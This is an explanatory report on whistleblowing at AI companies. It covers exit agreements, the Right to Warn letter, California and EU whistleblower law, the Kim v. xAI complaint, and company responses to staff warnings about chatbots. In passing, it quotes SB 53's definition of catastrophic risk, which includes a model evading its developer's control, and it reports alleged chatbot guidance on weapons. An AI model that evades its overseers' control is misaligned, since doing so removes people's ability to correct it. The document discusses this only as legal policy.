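Anonymity also offers less protection than it used to. In February 2026 it emerged that OpenAI's security team had built a special version of ChatGPT with access to the company's Slack messages, e-mail and documents. The team used it to compare leaked news articles with internal communications and work out which employees had had access to the information. Imagine a company with 3,000 employees and an article that draws on three documents, each of which one employee in ten can open. If access were random, the number of people who could open all three would be

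3,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 3

In practice the number would be larger, because members of a team can usually open the same files. But a source who quotes several documents still stands out. Careful sources therefore avoid exact wording and dates, which outsiders would need to check the story.

### Letters to regulators and legislators

A letter to a regulator can be more precise, because the writer can attach evidence without publishing it. The writer chooses what to include. Such letters are usually unsworn, although lying to a federal agency is a crime in the United States. The company may get to reply in private, and agencies often won't confirm an investigation, so the public may not see the reply or the outcome.

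Shane Jones avoided part of this problem by publishing his letter about Copilot Designer, which included prompts that anyone could type in. Someone who writes to an agency privately depends on it to act. Writing to a legislator brings more publicity but often less expertise, and companies don't have to answer letters like Casar's.

### Resignations

An employee who resigns can write anything her contract allows, and giving up her job makes the statement news. The statement is not made under oath, and the company can reply in equally general terms. It usually contains no documents, because quoting them could breach confidentiality. Many of these statements are about where AI is heading, and only a few describe a fault in a product.

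Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote on X that safety had taken second place to new products. Steven Adler, a safety researcher, left OpenAI late that year and said in January 2025 that the pace of AI development frightened him. Both were talking mainly about AI in general. Adler addressed chatbots in an October 2025 essay for The New York Times, where he asked OpenAI to prove, before allowing erotica, that it had dealt with ChatGPT's mental health risks.

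Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, reported that researchers responsible for guardrails at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly quit in the same week of February 2026. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI as it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She feared that the company would eventually exploit what users had confided to the chatbot. Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's safeguards research, wrote that the world was in peril from several crises at once, including AI, but did not report a particular fault in Claude.

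Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, quit Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that the two were "gambling with our lives". His warning was also about AI in general, and it was already familiar to his colleagues. "It's what we've all been saying", one of them wrote in a group chat quoted in The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Workers at OpenAI, Meta and Google also discussed his posts, and some urged their executives to pause development until proper safeguards were in place.

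Of the five, only Hitzig resigned over what OpenAI was doing with a chatbot people already used, and she objected to advertising, not to a dangerous answer. The other resignations are evidence that well-informed people fear what AI may become, but they are little help in judging whether ChatGPT or Claude was safe when each person left.

People who resign are also not representative of everyone who is worried. A Czech news report, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, describes video interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research published after Coxon left. The 12 interviewees work or have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. One of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at 10 per cent or more, but he stays because he believes his work directly reduces the danger. Palisade found its interviewees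 through its own contacts and admits that safety staff are over-represented, so the interviews can't show how common Nanda's view is either.

### Lawsuits over firings, and discovery

When fired critics sue, their lawyers write the complaint and include the facts that support the legal claims. Kim's complaint, for example, contains many dates and conversations but gives only his side. A complaint is usually unsworn, though a judge can penalise lawyers who make baseless allegations. The company can deny everything, ask the judge to dismiss the case, or argue that the contract requires private arbitration.

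Better evidence comes later, when witnesses testify under oath and the other side can question them. But many employment cases settle before then, often on terms that stop both sides from talking. Even if the settlement pays the critic fairly, the public may never learn whether her warning was right.

Discovery in a lawsuit can reveal warnings from people who are not parties to the case and never meant to publish them. Ravi Sinha's messages about Meta's romantic chatbots came out this way in New Mexico's case against the company. The side that obtains such documents chooses which ones to file, and the judge decides what stays sealed. Such messages are unsworn, but their writers were trying to persuade colleagues rather than a jury. If the state has quoted them misleadingly, the company can produce the rest of the exchange.

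Discovery can't recover a conversation that nobody wrote down, and senior executives may put little in writing. Discovery is also slow. Meta had already changed its rules by the time the public read Sinha's message.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Some contracts block several of these routes at once. In May 2024 news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign very broad secrecy and non-disparagement clauses or lose their vested equity, shares they had already earned. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, explain that signing would essentially have stopped former employees from criticising OpenAI indefinitely, even using public facts. By contrast, an ordinary confidentiality clause would stop a former tester from publishing the company's test results, but not from saying that she found a published answer dangerous.

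Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, refused to sign. According to AIWI, he risked about $2 million, or 85 per cent of his family's net worth. The family's total wealth was therefore roughly

$2,000,000 ÷ 0.85 ≈ $2,350,000

and losing the shares would have left about $350,000. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, write that OpenAI backed down in the face of media coverage. It apologised and promised not to enforce the clauses. Altman said that the company had never actually taken back anyone's vested shares, but a threat of this kind can keep people quiet without anyone carrying it out.

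More than 500 former employees may have been under such terms, according to a post on LessWrong, an internet forum, that AIWI cites. OpenAI had released some of them from the terms, but there was public confirmation for only five, according to the post. The number released could be much higher, since people have no particular reason to announce it. But the agreements make it hard to interpret the silence of anyone who left OpenAI before the reversal, because a former tester who said nothing about ChatGPT may have had no complaints or may have been protecting her savings.

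In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's agreements. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, the concern was that staff appeared to need the company's permission before raising problems with regulators. OpenAI insisted that its policy had never tried to bar such disclosures, and in October it published its whistleblowing policy. Employees' understanding of the rules matters more here than the company's intentions, because someone who reads in her contract that she needs permission will probably not look for a more generous policy elsewhere.

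### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, a few weeks after the exit agreements became news, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be ignoring those concerns. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

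- not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding money a worker has already earned;
- to set up a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation;
- to let current and former staff raise concerns publicly, provided they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

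The last principle is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee may be the one who decides that the other processes have failed. Saunders, who signed the letter, narrows the problem in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* by separating trade secrets, which could help another organisation copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions and safety measures that give no competitive advantage. A tester could then reveal that her employer had skipped a safety test without revealing how it built the model. The distinction would be less useful in a dispute like the one Balesni and Korbak had with OpenAI, where the safety concern was about the model's design.

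Six of the eight former employees who signed gave their names, but only one of the five current employees did. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous. Thirteen people are too few to prove anything, but the pattern is what one would expect if current staff have more to lose.

Everyone who signs an open letter has to accept the wording, so details tend to disappear, which weakens the letter as evidence. This one is unsworn and contains no example of a dangerous answer, a rushed launch or an overruled warning, and a company can welcome its principles without discussing anything it has done. In *The Open Letter*, Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, complained that the signers had concentrated on legal protection when they should have addressed the dangers of AI. Hammond has a point, but the signers could answer that they needed the protection before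 they could safely give details.

In July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development, KJZZ reported. The number of signatures is good evidence that the worry is widespread in the industry, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular chatbot is safe.

### Shares, visas and private arbitration

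OpenAI's clauses threatened shares that people had already earned. Unvested shares, which employees earn by staying, discourage criticism without any special clause. An engineer whose shares are worth $1.6 million and vest evenly over four years would keep $400,000 and lose $1.2 million if the company fired her after one year. She may think of that loss before objecting to a launch, even if nobody mentions it.

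Immigration rules can make speaking up even riskier. An engineer on an American H-1B visa, which depends on having an employer, may have to leave the country if she loses her job and can't quickly find another. One interviewee in *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) said that people in this position end up taking whatever work is available, and that he would leave a job himself only if he had another lined up.

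Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers between May and August 2022 and interviewed 21 of them about ethical concerns at work. Interviewees repeatedly brought up money. Some mentioned children or medical conditions as reasons not to act, while one found it easier to leave because he had received life insurance money after his father's death. Others feared a bad reference. A director told one interviewee that his contract protected him from being fired, but that his career in the aid sector was pretty much over.

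Speaking up sometimes worked. An engineer who refused to take part in a rushed update to hospital software got his manager to reconsider whether it was necessary. Another objected that a program's rounding of map coordinates could wrongly deny people flood insurance, and he quit after his manager threatened to fire him. Widder and colleagues recruited people who already had concerns, so they could not estimate how common such experiences are. Only one interviewee worked for a big technology company at the time, and well-paid AI researchers may find it easier to quit than most of the other interviewees did.

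In private arbitration, an arbitrator decides a dispute instead of a judge and jury, usually without a public hearing. If a fired tester has to arbitrate, outsiders may never see her complaint or the company's documents. Arbitration can also restrict what people say. Meta used an arbitration clause to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, its former director of public policy, from promoting her critical book about the company. Transformer reports that at a public event in London, she pointedly sealed her lips whenever the conversation came near Facebook. The book was already out, so the clause limited her promotion of it more than the public's access to it.

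### Less obvious reasons for silence

Many people stay quiet for reasons unrelated to their contracts. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a study in which AI workers kept safety concerns to themselves for fear of damaging their reputations. In Widder's survey, hostile managers discouraged people from objecting, but so did friendly ones, because people didn't want to upset them. One man found it easier to object when he worked remotely and cared less about his manager's opinion.

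Some employees don't know how to report a concern. In *Call on AI companies*, an appeal for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, one insider admits being poorly informed about the procedures at work and uncomfortable asking about them. Another expected an official report to lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than a firing. Such consequences, such as a dull assignment or a smaller bonus, are very hard to prove and would not appear in any count of fired critics.

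Surveys of developers suggest that private doubts are common. Researchers in Oslo analysed a 2024 survey of 421 software developers and found that over half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. The survey covered developers in general, and regret about a project is much broader than a warning about a chatbot. According to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), most engineers would ignore the problem when placed in a compromising position. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* is closer to the subject. It describes research that found workplace culture keeps AI engineers from acting on risks they recognise, though the researchers still plan to test this on a larger sample.

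AI Impacts, a research group, reached 1,489 people in a survey begun in December 2024, but it asked about the risk of human extinction and other permanent harm to humanity, not about internal warnings. The median estimate of that risk was 10 per cent, and only about a tenth of those contacted replied. AIWI and Coventry University have been running a more relevant survey, which asks staff at six AI companies what stops them from speaking up, but AIWI does not appear to have published the results. Until somebody publishes such data, nobody can say what share of the people who build and test chatbots have warned their employer, or how many of those warnings the companies overruled.

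### Why so many named critics have lost their jobs

Many of the best-known critics of AI companies, such as Kim and Blake Lemoine, are people whose employers fired them. It would be a mistake to conclude that companies fire most critics. Imagine that 100 employees warn about a chatbot and the company fires ten of them. Five of the ten go public, because they have little left to lose and a lawsuit to win. Of the 90 who keep their jobs, only two go public. The share of fired people among the named critics is then

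5 ÷ (5 + 2) ≈ 71%

although the company fired only 10 per cent of those who warned it.

The best figures on what happens to whistleblowers come from research on corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, reading about 800 news articles on each. Someone other than the company's management exposed 152 of them. Employees exposed 26 of those 152 cases (17 per cent), auditors 16, and the Securities and Exchange Commission ten.

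Dyck and colleagues also looked at what happened to employees who exposed fraud, using a slightly different set of 27 cases. In ten, the employee stayed unnamed. In 14 of the other 17, or 82 per cent, the employee was out of a job, had quit under pressure or had significantly different duties. By contrast, none of the 17 journalists who exposed a fraud had moved to a lower job a year later, while 12 per cent of comparable colleagues had.

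Dyck and colleagues studied only scandals that became public and mostly ended in settlements of at least $3 million, so their figure of 82 per cent does not measure the risk to an ordinary employee who raises a problem. If a manager listened to a worried accountant and quietly corrected the books, the case would not be in the sample. Five of the 17 named cases also involved a lawsuit for wrongful termination, and the researchers could not tell whether the company had fired the employee for an internal warning or the employee had exposed the fraud in revenge for being fired.

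The public record can also understate internal objections. Fired critics who accept a settlement may have to keep quiet, and others may decide that publicity would ruin their chances of another job. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) found no new publicly reported whistleblower or retaliation case at OpenAI between the summer and November of 2025, even though those months included the "Code Orange" over ChatGPT's safer version.

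Money also affects who comes forward. American law lets people who expose fraud against the government collect 15 to 30 per cent of what it recovers. In healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds that came out through someone other than management, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. A tester who reports that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice can't usually expect a reward like that.

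### How to weigh a warning

A dated record is the best starting point for judging a claimed warning. After a failure, people remember having had doubts, and reporters look for those who did. If 40 employees each worry about a different danger and one danger becomes real, the employee who worried about it will seem prescient. A message from before the failure at least shows that the critic didn't improve the prediction afterwards.

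The warning should also be specific. Imagine 200 launches, of which 100 go badly. Staff express general unease before 80 of the bad launches and 60 of the good ones, so the chance that a launch with uneasy staff goes badly is

80 ÷ (80 + 60) ≈ 57%

which is hardly better than a coin toss. But suppose that someone names a particular fault, with an example, before 20 of the bad launches and only one of the good ones. The chance is then 20 ÷ 21, or about 95 per cent. Reviewers who ignore a vague complaint may be making a reasonable decision, even if the launch later fails.

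Corroboration has to come from a source that does not rely on the critic's account. Ten news articles about one complaint still count as one source. An old internal message, an admission by the company, or an outsider's repeat of the test is much stronger evidence.

Whether a critic gains from being believed also matters, though less than people tend to think. A critic with a lawsuit may still be right. Kokotajlo's willingness to lose $2 million is strong evidence that he was sincere, but not that his fears about AI were correct. The company's denials deserve as much suspicion as the critic's claims, since the company usually has more money at stake.

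Finally, the same facts may have another explanation, such as a fault that was real but extremely rare. The table shows how these tests apply to Jones's claim that Copilot Designer added sexual and violent details to innocent requests, and to the suggestion by Kim's lawyers that he foresaw Grok's sexualised images.

| Test | Jones on Copilot Designer | Kim's lawyers on Grok's images |
|---|---|---|
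| Recorded in time? | Yes. He reported it to Microsoft about three months before he went public | Not publicly. The complaint dates from after the images |
| Specific? | Yes. He named requests such as "car accident" | No. The warning was about resources for safety |
| Corroborated? | Yes. Journalists got similar pictures | No. Nobody else has publicly confirmed the warning |
| Does the critic gain? | Not obviously, and he risked his job | Yes. He is seeking damages |
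| Rival explanation? | He may have picked the worst of many pictures | A complaint about resources would fit almost any later failure |

Even if Jones chose the worst pictures, the tool still produced them in response to harmless requests, so his claim holds up fairly well.

The low score in the other column applies only to Kim's claim about images. His warning that Grok treated racial groups differently scores higher because he says he put it in a written report and sent it to several people at xAI. If discovery turned up a message from December 2024 in which he asked for a guardrail against undressing real people, the image claim would pass the first two tests, and the lawyers' word "prescient" would be fair.

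## What the law protects, and what it leaves out

A fired critic can lose her lawsuit even if she proves that she warned her employer early and in detail. Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, and a company can release a dangerous chatbot without breaking any law. The testers who found GPT-4o slightly off in April 2025 were right, but it is hard to name a statute they could have accused OpenAI of violating. In nearly every American state, an employer can fire someone for any reason that no law or contract forbids. OpenAI could therefore probably have fired the testers for objecting, though it doesn't appear to have done so.

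Kim's lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, had to connect his warnings about Grok to particular laws. In the complaint, they cite a federal law on spreading instructions for weapons, a California statute on discrimination by AI systems, and state laws against unfair competition and misleading consumers.

### Which reports California protects

Kim's main claim rests on *Section 1102.5* of the California Labor Code (2024), which lets an employee report a problem to a government or law enforcement agency, to someone with authority over her, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct it. She can also give evidence to a public body holding an inquiry. The list does not include journalists, users or outside testing groups such as METR. A letter to the Federal Trade Commission, like the one Shane Jones sent about Copilot Designer, would go to a recipient on the list, but a post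 on X would not.

The employee also needs "reasonable cause to believe" that her information discloses a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. She can be mistaken, as long as her belief was reasonable. The section doesn't require her to cite a law in her report, although a report that does is easier to defend later. The protection applies even if reporting problems is part of her job, which matters to red-teamers because their job is to find faults. It also applies if the company fires her because it thinks she may be about to report something.

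"Employer" includes some companies that get workers through a labour contractor, so Google's argument that its raters worked for GlobalLogic would not necessarily defeat a claim by a rater in California.

Kim's warnings meet these requirements to different degrees. His lawyers say that Grok's answers about bombs and biological weapons could break the law if xAI knew, or had reason to know, that a user intended violence. xAI could reply that Kim never identified such a user, and that he was describing what Grok might do one day rather than disclosing a violation.

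The warning about racial bias has a different weakness. The California statute states that nobody "should be discriminated against" in the design or use of AI systems, and xAI could argue that "should" expresses an aim rather than a prohibition. Kim has also sued for wrongful discharge in violation of public policy, and a statement of the state's aims may carry more weight in that claim.

The consumer law could be the most useful to other chatbot critics. Companies commonly describe their chatbots as safe, so an employee who finds a serious danger may also have found a false statement to customers. But the employee still needs to point to a claim specific enough to be false. Kim believed that xAI was misrepresenting Grok to the public as safe and unbiased, but Kim's complaint doesn't quote any advertisement.

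### Who has to prove what

The California Supreme Court's *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (2022) settled how judges should decide such cases. Wallen Lawson looked after PPG's paint in Lowe's hardware stores. He said his supervisor told him to tint slow-selling paint the wrong colour, so that Lowe's would have to sell it at a deep discount and PPG wouldn't have to buy it back. Lawson complained twice to the company's anonymous ethics hotline. PPG investigated and eventually told the supervisor to stop, but left him in charge of Lawson. Some months later PPG fired Lawson, who had often missed his sales targets and scored badly in evaluations.

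A federal judge ruled for PPG because Lawson had not shown that his poor performance was a pretext. The California Supreme Court held that he did not have to show this. State law instead prescribes two steps:

1. The employee must show that retaliation for her report was a contributing factor in the firing, meaning that it helped to bring the decision about, even if there were other reasons. She must prove this by a preponderance of the evidence, which means that it is more likely than not.
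2. The employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway, for legitimate and independent reasons.

The law attaches no percentages to these standards, but invented ones help show the difference. Suppose jurors think it 60 per cent likely that a tester's report contributed to her firing, and 65 per cent likely that the company would have fired her anyway for missing deadlines. She succeeds at the first step because 60 per cent is more than half. If the company had to show only that its claim was more likely than not, 65 per cent would be enough for it to win. But the company needs clear and convincing evidence, which has to make its claim highly probable. At 65 per cent it probably falls short, so the tester would probably win.

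This helps people whose employers had real complaints about them. An AI company can still lose after proving that an employee broke its confidentiality rules, if her warning also influenced the decision to fire her and the company can't show that it would have fired her for the breach alone. But the two steps help only someone who made a protected report. Ryan Beiermeister opposed ChatGPT's adult mode inside OpenAI, but the press hasn't reported that she accused the company of breaking any law. If she never did, she might have no claim under this section even if OpenAI fired her for her opposition.

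### Kim's warnings and the 90-day rule

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 497* (2023) created a presumption, in effect since January 2024, that an employee's retaliation claim is valid if her employer punishes her within 90 days of a protected report. The employer can rebut the presumption. It mainly helps employees establish a basic case and survive early challenges, according to the California Public Agency Labor & Employment Blog. The rule is in section 98.6 of the Labor Code, which covers the reports that section 1102.5 protects, and Kim has sued under both sections.

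Ba fired Kim on 15 September 2025, so the period begins on

15 September − 90 days = 17 June 2025

The complaint mostly gives months without exact days, which is why the table shows ranges.

| When Kim says he complained | Subject and recipient | Days before the firing | Within 90 days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Too few resources for safety; Hendrycks and Ba | 258–288 | No |
| January 2025 | Guidance on bombs and biological weapons; Hendrycks, also Ba | 227–257 | No |
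| Undated, after the bias study began around June 2025 | Early signs of bias; Ba | Unknown | Unclear |
| July 2025 | Stronger biological tests and refusal training; Paster | 46–76 | Yes |
| August 2025 | Written report on discrimination; legal department and others | 15–45 | Yes |
| 12 September 2025 | Progress report on the safety project; Musk | 3 | Yes |

The August report looks strongest. It was in writing, it went to lawyers who presumably had the authority to investigate, and Ba received a copy. The conversation with Musk took place closer to the firing, but Kim's lawyers don't say that Ba knew what Kim had told Musk. xAI might argue that Paster, who led a research team, had no authority to correct the problem Kim raised in July. The warnings from the previous winter can still support Kim's case, but he would have to prove they were connected to the firing without relying on the presumption.

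xAI could try to avoid the presumption altogether by arguing that none of these conversations disclosed a violation. It could also rely on what Ba allegedly said at the time, that the safety project was "not working out". That answer carries a risk, because the project produced the report on discrimination. The company would need evidence that Kim's work was poor, such as criticism of his methods from before August, and not just that his conclusions were unwelcome. If xAI blamed the job cuts that began on 12 September, it would help to have a list from before that date with Kim's name on it.

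An employee who wins under section 98.6 is entitled to her job back and her lost wages. She can also receive a penalty of up to $10,000, which is unlikely to deter a large AI company. For someone who lost valuable unvested shares, compensation for them could matter far more, and Kim is asking for it.

### California's law for the largest AI developers

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, two weeks after xAI fired Kim. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Worker protection regulation in Act on frontier artificial intelligence models*. It protects certain employees who report a danger even if the company has broken no other law, but the danger has to be enormous.

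SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later stages such as reinforcement learning. At these companies, it protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). An engineer who tests for biological risks should qualify, but a rater who checks medical answers or a policy specialist who objects to romantic chatbots probably would not.

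The danger must come from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
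- evade the control of its developer or user.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) excludes information that anyone can already get in a similar form from another source. A chatbot would not meet the definition just by repeating a widely available recipe for a poison.

Most of the chatbot failures that staff have warned about fall well below this threshold. Grok's antisemitic posts and sexualised images did not threaten 50 lives at once. Sycophancy may contribute to deaths, but in separate conversations, which the law does not add together. A chatbot that contributed to 52 separate deaths in a year would not meet the definition. Kim's warning about biological weapons fits the first item on the list almost exactly, but xAI fired him before the law existed.

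SB 53 also protects employees who report that a developer has violated the act, and this may prove the more useful protection. Developers whose annual revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. If a company publicly promises a test before each launch and then skips it, a safety engineer can report a violation without proving that the model is dangerous. If the law had applied in 2024, staff who complained about GPT-4o's single week of testing could have compared the schedule with OpenAI's published rules. But the framework only has to cover catastrophic risks, so a company could drop a sycophancy test without violating it.

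Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. The developers must send the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation and give officers and directors quarterly summaries, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Those summaries would make it harder for executives to claim later that they never heard of a warning. However, anonymity may offer little protection on a small team where only four people know a test result.

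Reports to the state's attorney general are exempt from public records requests. Starting in 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised figures on them each year, which may give the public its first official count of such warnings.

### Other states, Congress and Europe

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also require AI companies to disclose information about safety. RAISE appears to leave whistleblower protection to the state's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law. That law is broader than California's in that it protects employees who reasonably believe their employer's conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the conduct is legal. Illinois's general Whistleblower Act contains a similar provision. A tester in New York who found that a chatbot was giving suicidal users instructions might therefore have better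 protection than a colleague doing the same work in San Francisco.

A lawsuit by Musk's AI company could weaken the disclosure laws. The company is challenging California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and argues that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment. A judge refused to suspend the law, and the company appealed. A broad ruling in its favour could endanger the transparency requirements in SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. The argument works less well against a ban on retaliation, which doesn't force a company to publish anything. But if companies no longer had to publish safety frameworks, employees could no longer report their employer for breaking one.

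Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. The bill would protect people who report violations of federal law involving AI, or a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It would cover much of what California's law leaves out. Congress does not appear to have passed it, and if it is still pending when the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

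The European Union's Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain areas, which have included the AI Act since August 2026. Once an employee shows that she made a protected report and suffered harm at work, the employer has to prove that it had other, justified grounds, even if the harm came more than 90 days after the report. The directive also protects some disclosures to the press, for instance when the public is in imminent danger. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose models, opened a channel for confidential tips in November 2025.

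That channel would suit an allegation like the one in Kim's complaint, that Ba misdescribed a coding model to escape European tests. The directive would give limited help to an engineer fired in California by an American company, since she would normally have to bring her employment claim there. It also covers only breaches of EU law, so it applies to a chatbot's flattery or bad medical advice only if an EU rule forbids it.

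### Arbitration and the SpaceX engineers

A critic with a good claim may still have to pursue it in private arbitration, because many employers have staff agree to this in advance. The eight engineers who sued SpaceX, now xAI's owner, had all signed such agreements, and their case shows how limited the exceptions to them are.

In June 2022 a group of SpaceX engineers circulated an open letter that criticised Elon Musk's sexual jokes on Twitter and urged executives to enforce the company's policy against harassment. SpaceX fired four the next day and the others within weeks, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Engineers Fired After Calling Out Elon Musk's Sexual Remarks*. They sued in 2024 for retaliation, harassment and discrimination, and claimed that Musk had personally ordered the firings. SpaceX denies the allegations, according to Boursorama's *SpaceX doit faire face à des accusations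 de discrimination sexuelle*.

On 10 November 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one that SpaceX could not force them into arbitration. The judges relied on a 2022 law that lets people with sexual harassment disputes go to court even if they have signed an arbitration agreement. Congress passed it after reports that companies were using arbitration to hide sexual misconduct.

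SpaceX argued that the engineers first had to show a harassment claim strong enough to survive a motion to dismiss. The majority held that they only had to allege that the conduct was harassment, and that a claim of being fired for opposing it was close enough to count. According to Bradley Arant Boult Cummings' *Lost in SpaceX* (2026), the judges also reaffirmed the Ninth Circuit's August decision in *Ding v. Structure Therapeutics, Inc* (2026) that the exception covers an employee's whole case. So an engineer who sued over both harassment and an unsafe chatbot could keep both claims in court.

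Judge Eric Tung dissented, warning that workers could now escape arbitration by saying "the magic words". Lawyers for fired employees do have a reason to look for a harassment claim to add, but many chatbot critics have no plausible one.

The ruling does not protect someone whose only complaint is that a chatbot helps people build bombs. Kim has not sued for harassment, so if he signed an agreement like the engineers', xAI could ask a judge to send his case to arbitration. SpaceX can still contest all of the engineers' claims, and the court has not yet tested any of the allegations.

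### Whether to protect warnings about danger

The best argument for wider protection is that legislators are slow and chatbots fail in unexpected ways. When testers first noticed that a model was encouraging delusions, no legislature had considered the problem. A law that protects only reports of illegality gives the least protection to employees who discover a new kind of harm, even though the public may need their warnings most. It is also unreasonable to expect an engineer to research weapons law and consumer law before she tells her manager about a frightening transcript.

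Companies worry about trade secrets. Section 1102.5 already lets an employer act against someone who breaches the confidentiality of trade secrets, and SB 53 directs the attorney general to consider trade secrets before passing a report to other officials. A law can also protect reports to a regulator without protecting leaks to the press. But some warnings, such as Balesni and Korbak's, are about the secret design, so broad exceptions for trade secrets could leave some of the most serious reports unprotected.

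Security raises a similar problem. A report that explains how to get instructions for a biological weapon out of a chatbot could help someone who wants to build one, and a government office that collects such reports would attract spies and hackers. This is a good reason to keep reports confidential and leave out working prompts where possible, but a weaker reason to discourage reporting, because the flaw in the chatbot exists whether or not anybody writes it down, and a user may find it next.

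The third objection is that wider protection would encourage meritless claims. PPG told the California Supreme Court that the contributing-factor test would send too many of them to trial. The judges answered that an employer can still win before trial by showing that it would have made the same decision anyway, and that PPG should take any complaint about the standard to the legislature. Employers also have reason to worry about the 90-day presumption, since an employee who expects to be fired could quickly report a danger to improve her position. She would still need reasonable cause for the report, and a company that had documented her poor work beforehand could rebut the presumption.

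Protecting reports of danger would make this problem worse, because danger is harder to define than illegality. A judge can compare a company's conduct with the text of a statute, but experts disagree about how much risk is acceptable in a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use. Jurors might second-guess ordinary launch decisions. SB 53 avoids this by setting thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, which are clear but exclude nearly everything that has gone wrong with chatbots so far.

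New York's wording, "substantial and specific danger", is a reasonable compromise. It would probably not protect a tester who said only that GPT-4o felt slightly off. It might well have protected Gretchen Krueger if OpenAI had punished her for reporting in 2020 that its model gave detailed, disturbing answers about eating disorders and suicide.

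## How companies respond, and what changes afterwards

Even a law that stops a company from firing a critic can't make the company take her advice. Some companies have responded to warnings about their chatbots without changing anything. X and xAI did not reply to detailed questions about Grok's sexualised images, according to Hindustan Times. Meta accused New Mexico's attorney general of cherry-picking its employees' messages. OpenAI gave another reason for firing Balesni, Korbak and Wang.

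Companies have also responded by changing their products or how they operate. xAI blocked some of the reported output by restricting Grok's image editing. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o, and Meta rewrote its rules to delete the passages on flirting with children. OpenAI also changed its launch process so that testers' doubts can block a launch.

Blocking an output is quick but doesn't change the model, and reporters were still getting sexualised images from Grok weeks after a block. Withdrawing a model removes the fault until engineers train another model with the same reward signals. A new rule can improve every later version if raters and engineers follow it. Changing who approves launches could catch faults nobody has thought of yet, but outsiders rarely learn whether the people now in charge have ever refused one.

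A company can also fire critics whose advice it accepts, as OpenAI did when it fired the three researchers and endorsed their recommendations within a week.

### Did change follow the warning or the publicity?

The table lists seven warnings with at least approximate dates. The third column gives the date the problem became public, even if the warning itself came out later.

| Company and warning | Warning given | Problem public | Change | Warning to change | Publicity to change | Same problem? |
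|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: letting the companion app Replika use its model | 2020 | 2025 | 2021: banned adult content in apps built with its tools | About 1 year | Change came about 4 years earlier | Partly |
| Meta: romantic chats with teenagers | By March 2024 | April 2025 | August 2025: deleted the rules allowing them | 17 months | 4 months | Yes |
| xAI: too few resources for safety (alleged) | December 2024 | Around the start of 2026 | Mid-January 2026: restricted image editing | 13 months | Weeks | Not clearly |
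| OpenAI: GPT-4o felt "slightly off" | Before 24 April 2025 | 24 April 2025 | 28 April 2025: began withdrawing the update | At least 4 days | 4 days | Probably |
| xAI: Grok treated racial groups differently (alleged) | June or early July 2025 | 8 July 2025 | 8 July 2025: disabled the bot and deleted an instruction | Up to about 5 weeks | Same day | Not clearly |
| OpenAI: a user writing about gun violence | June 2025 | February 2026 | By 26 February 2026: revised its rule on telling the police | 8 months | At most 16 days | Yes, though accounts of the warning differ |
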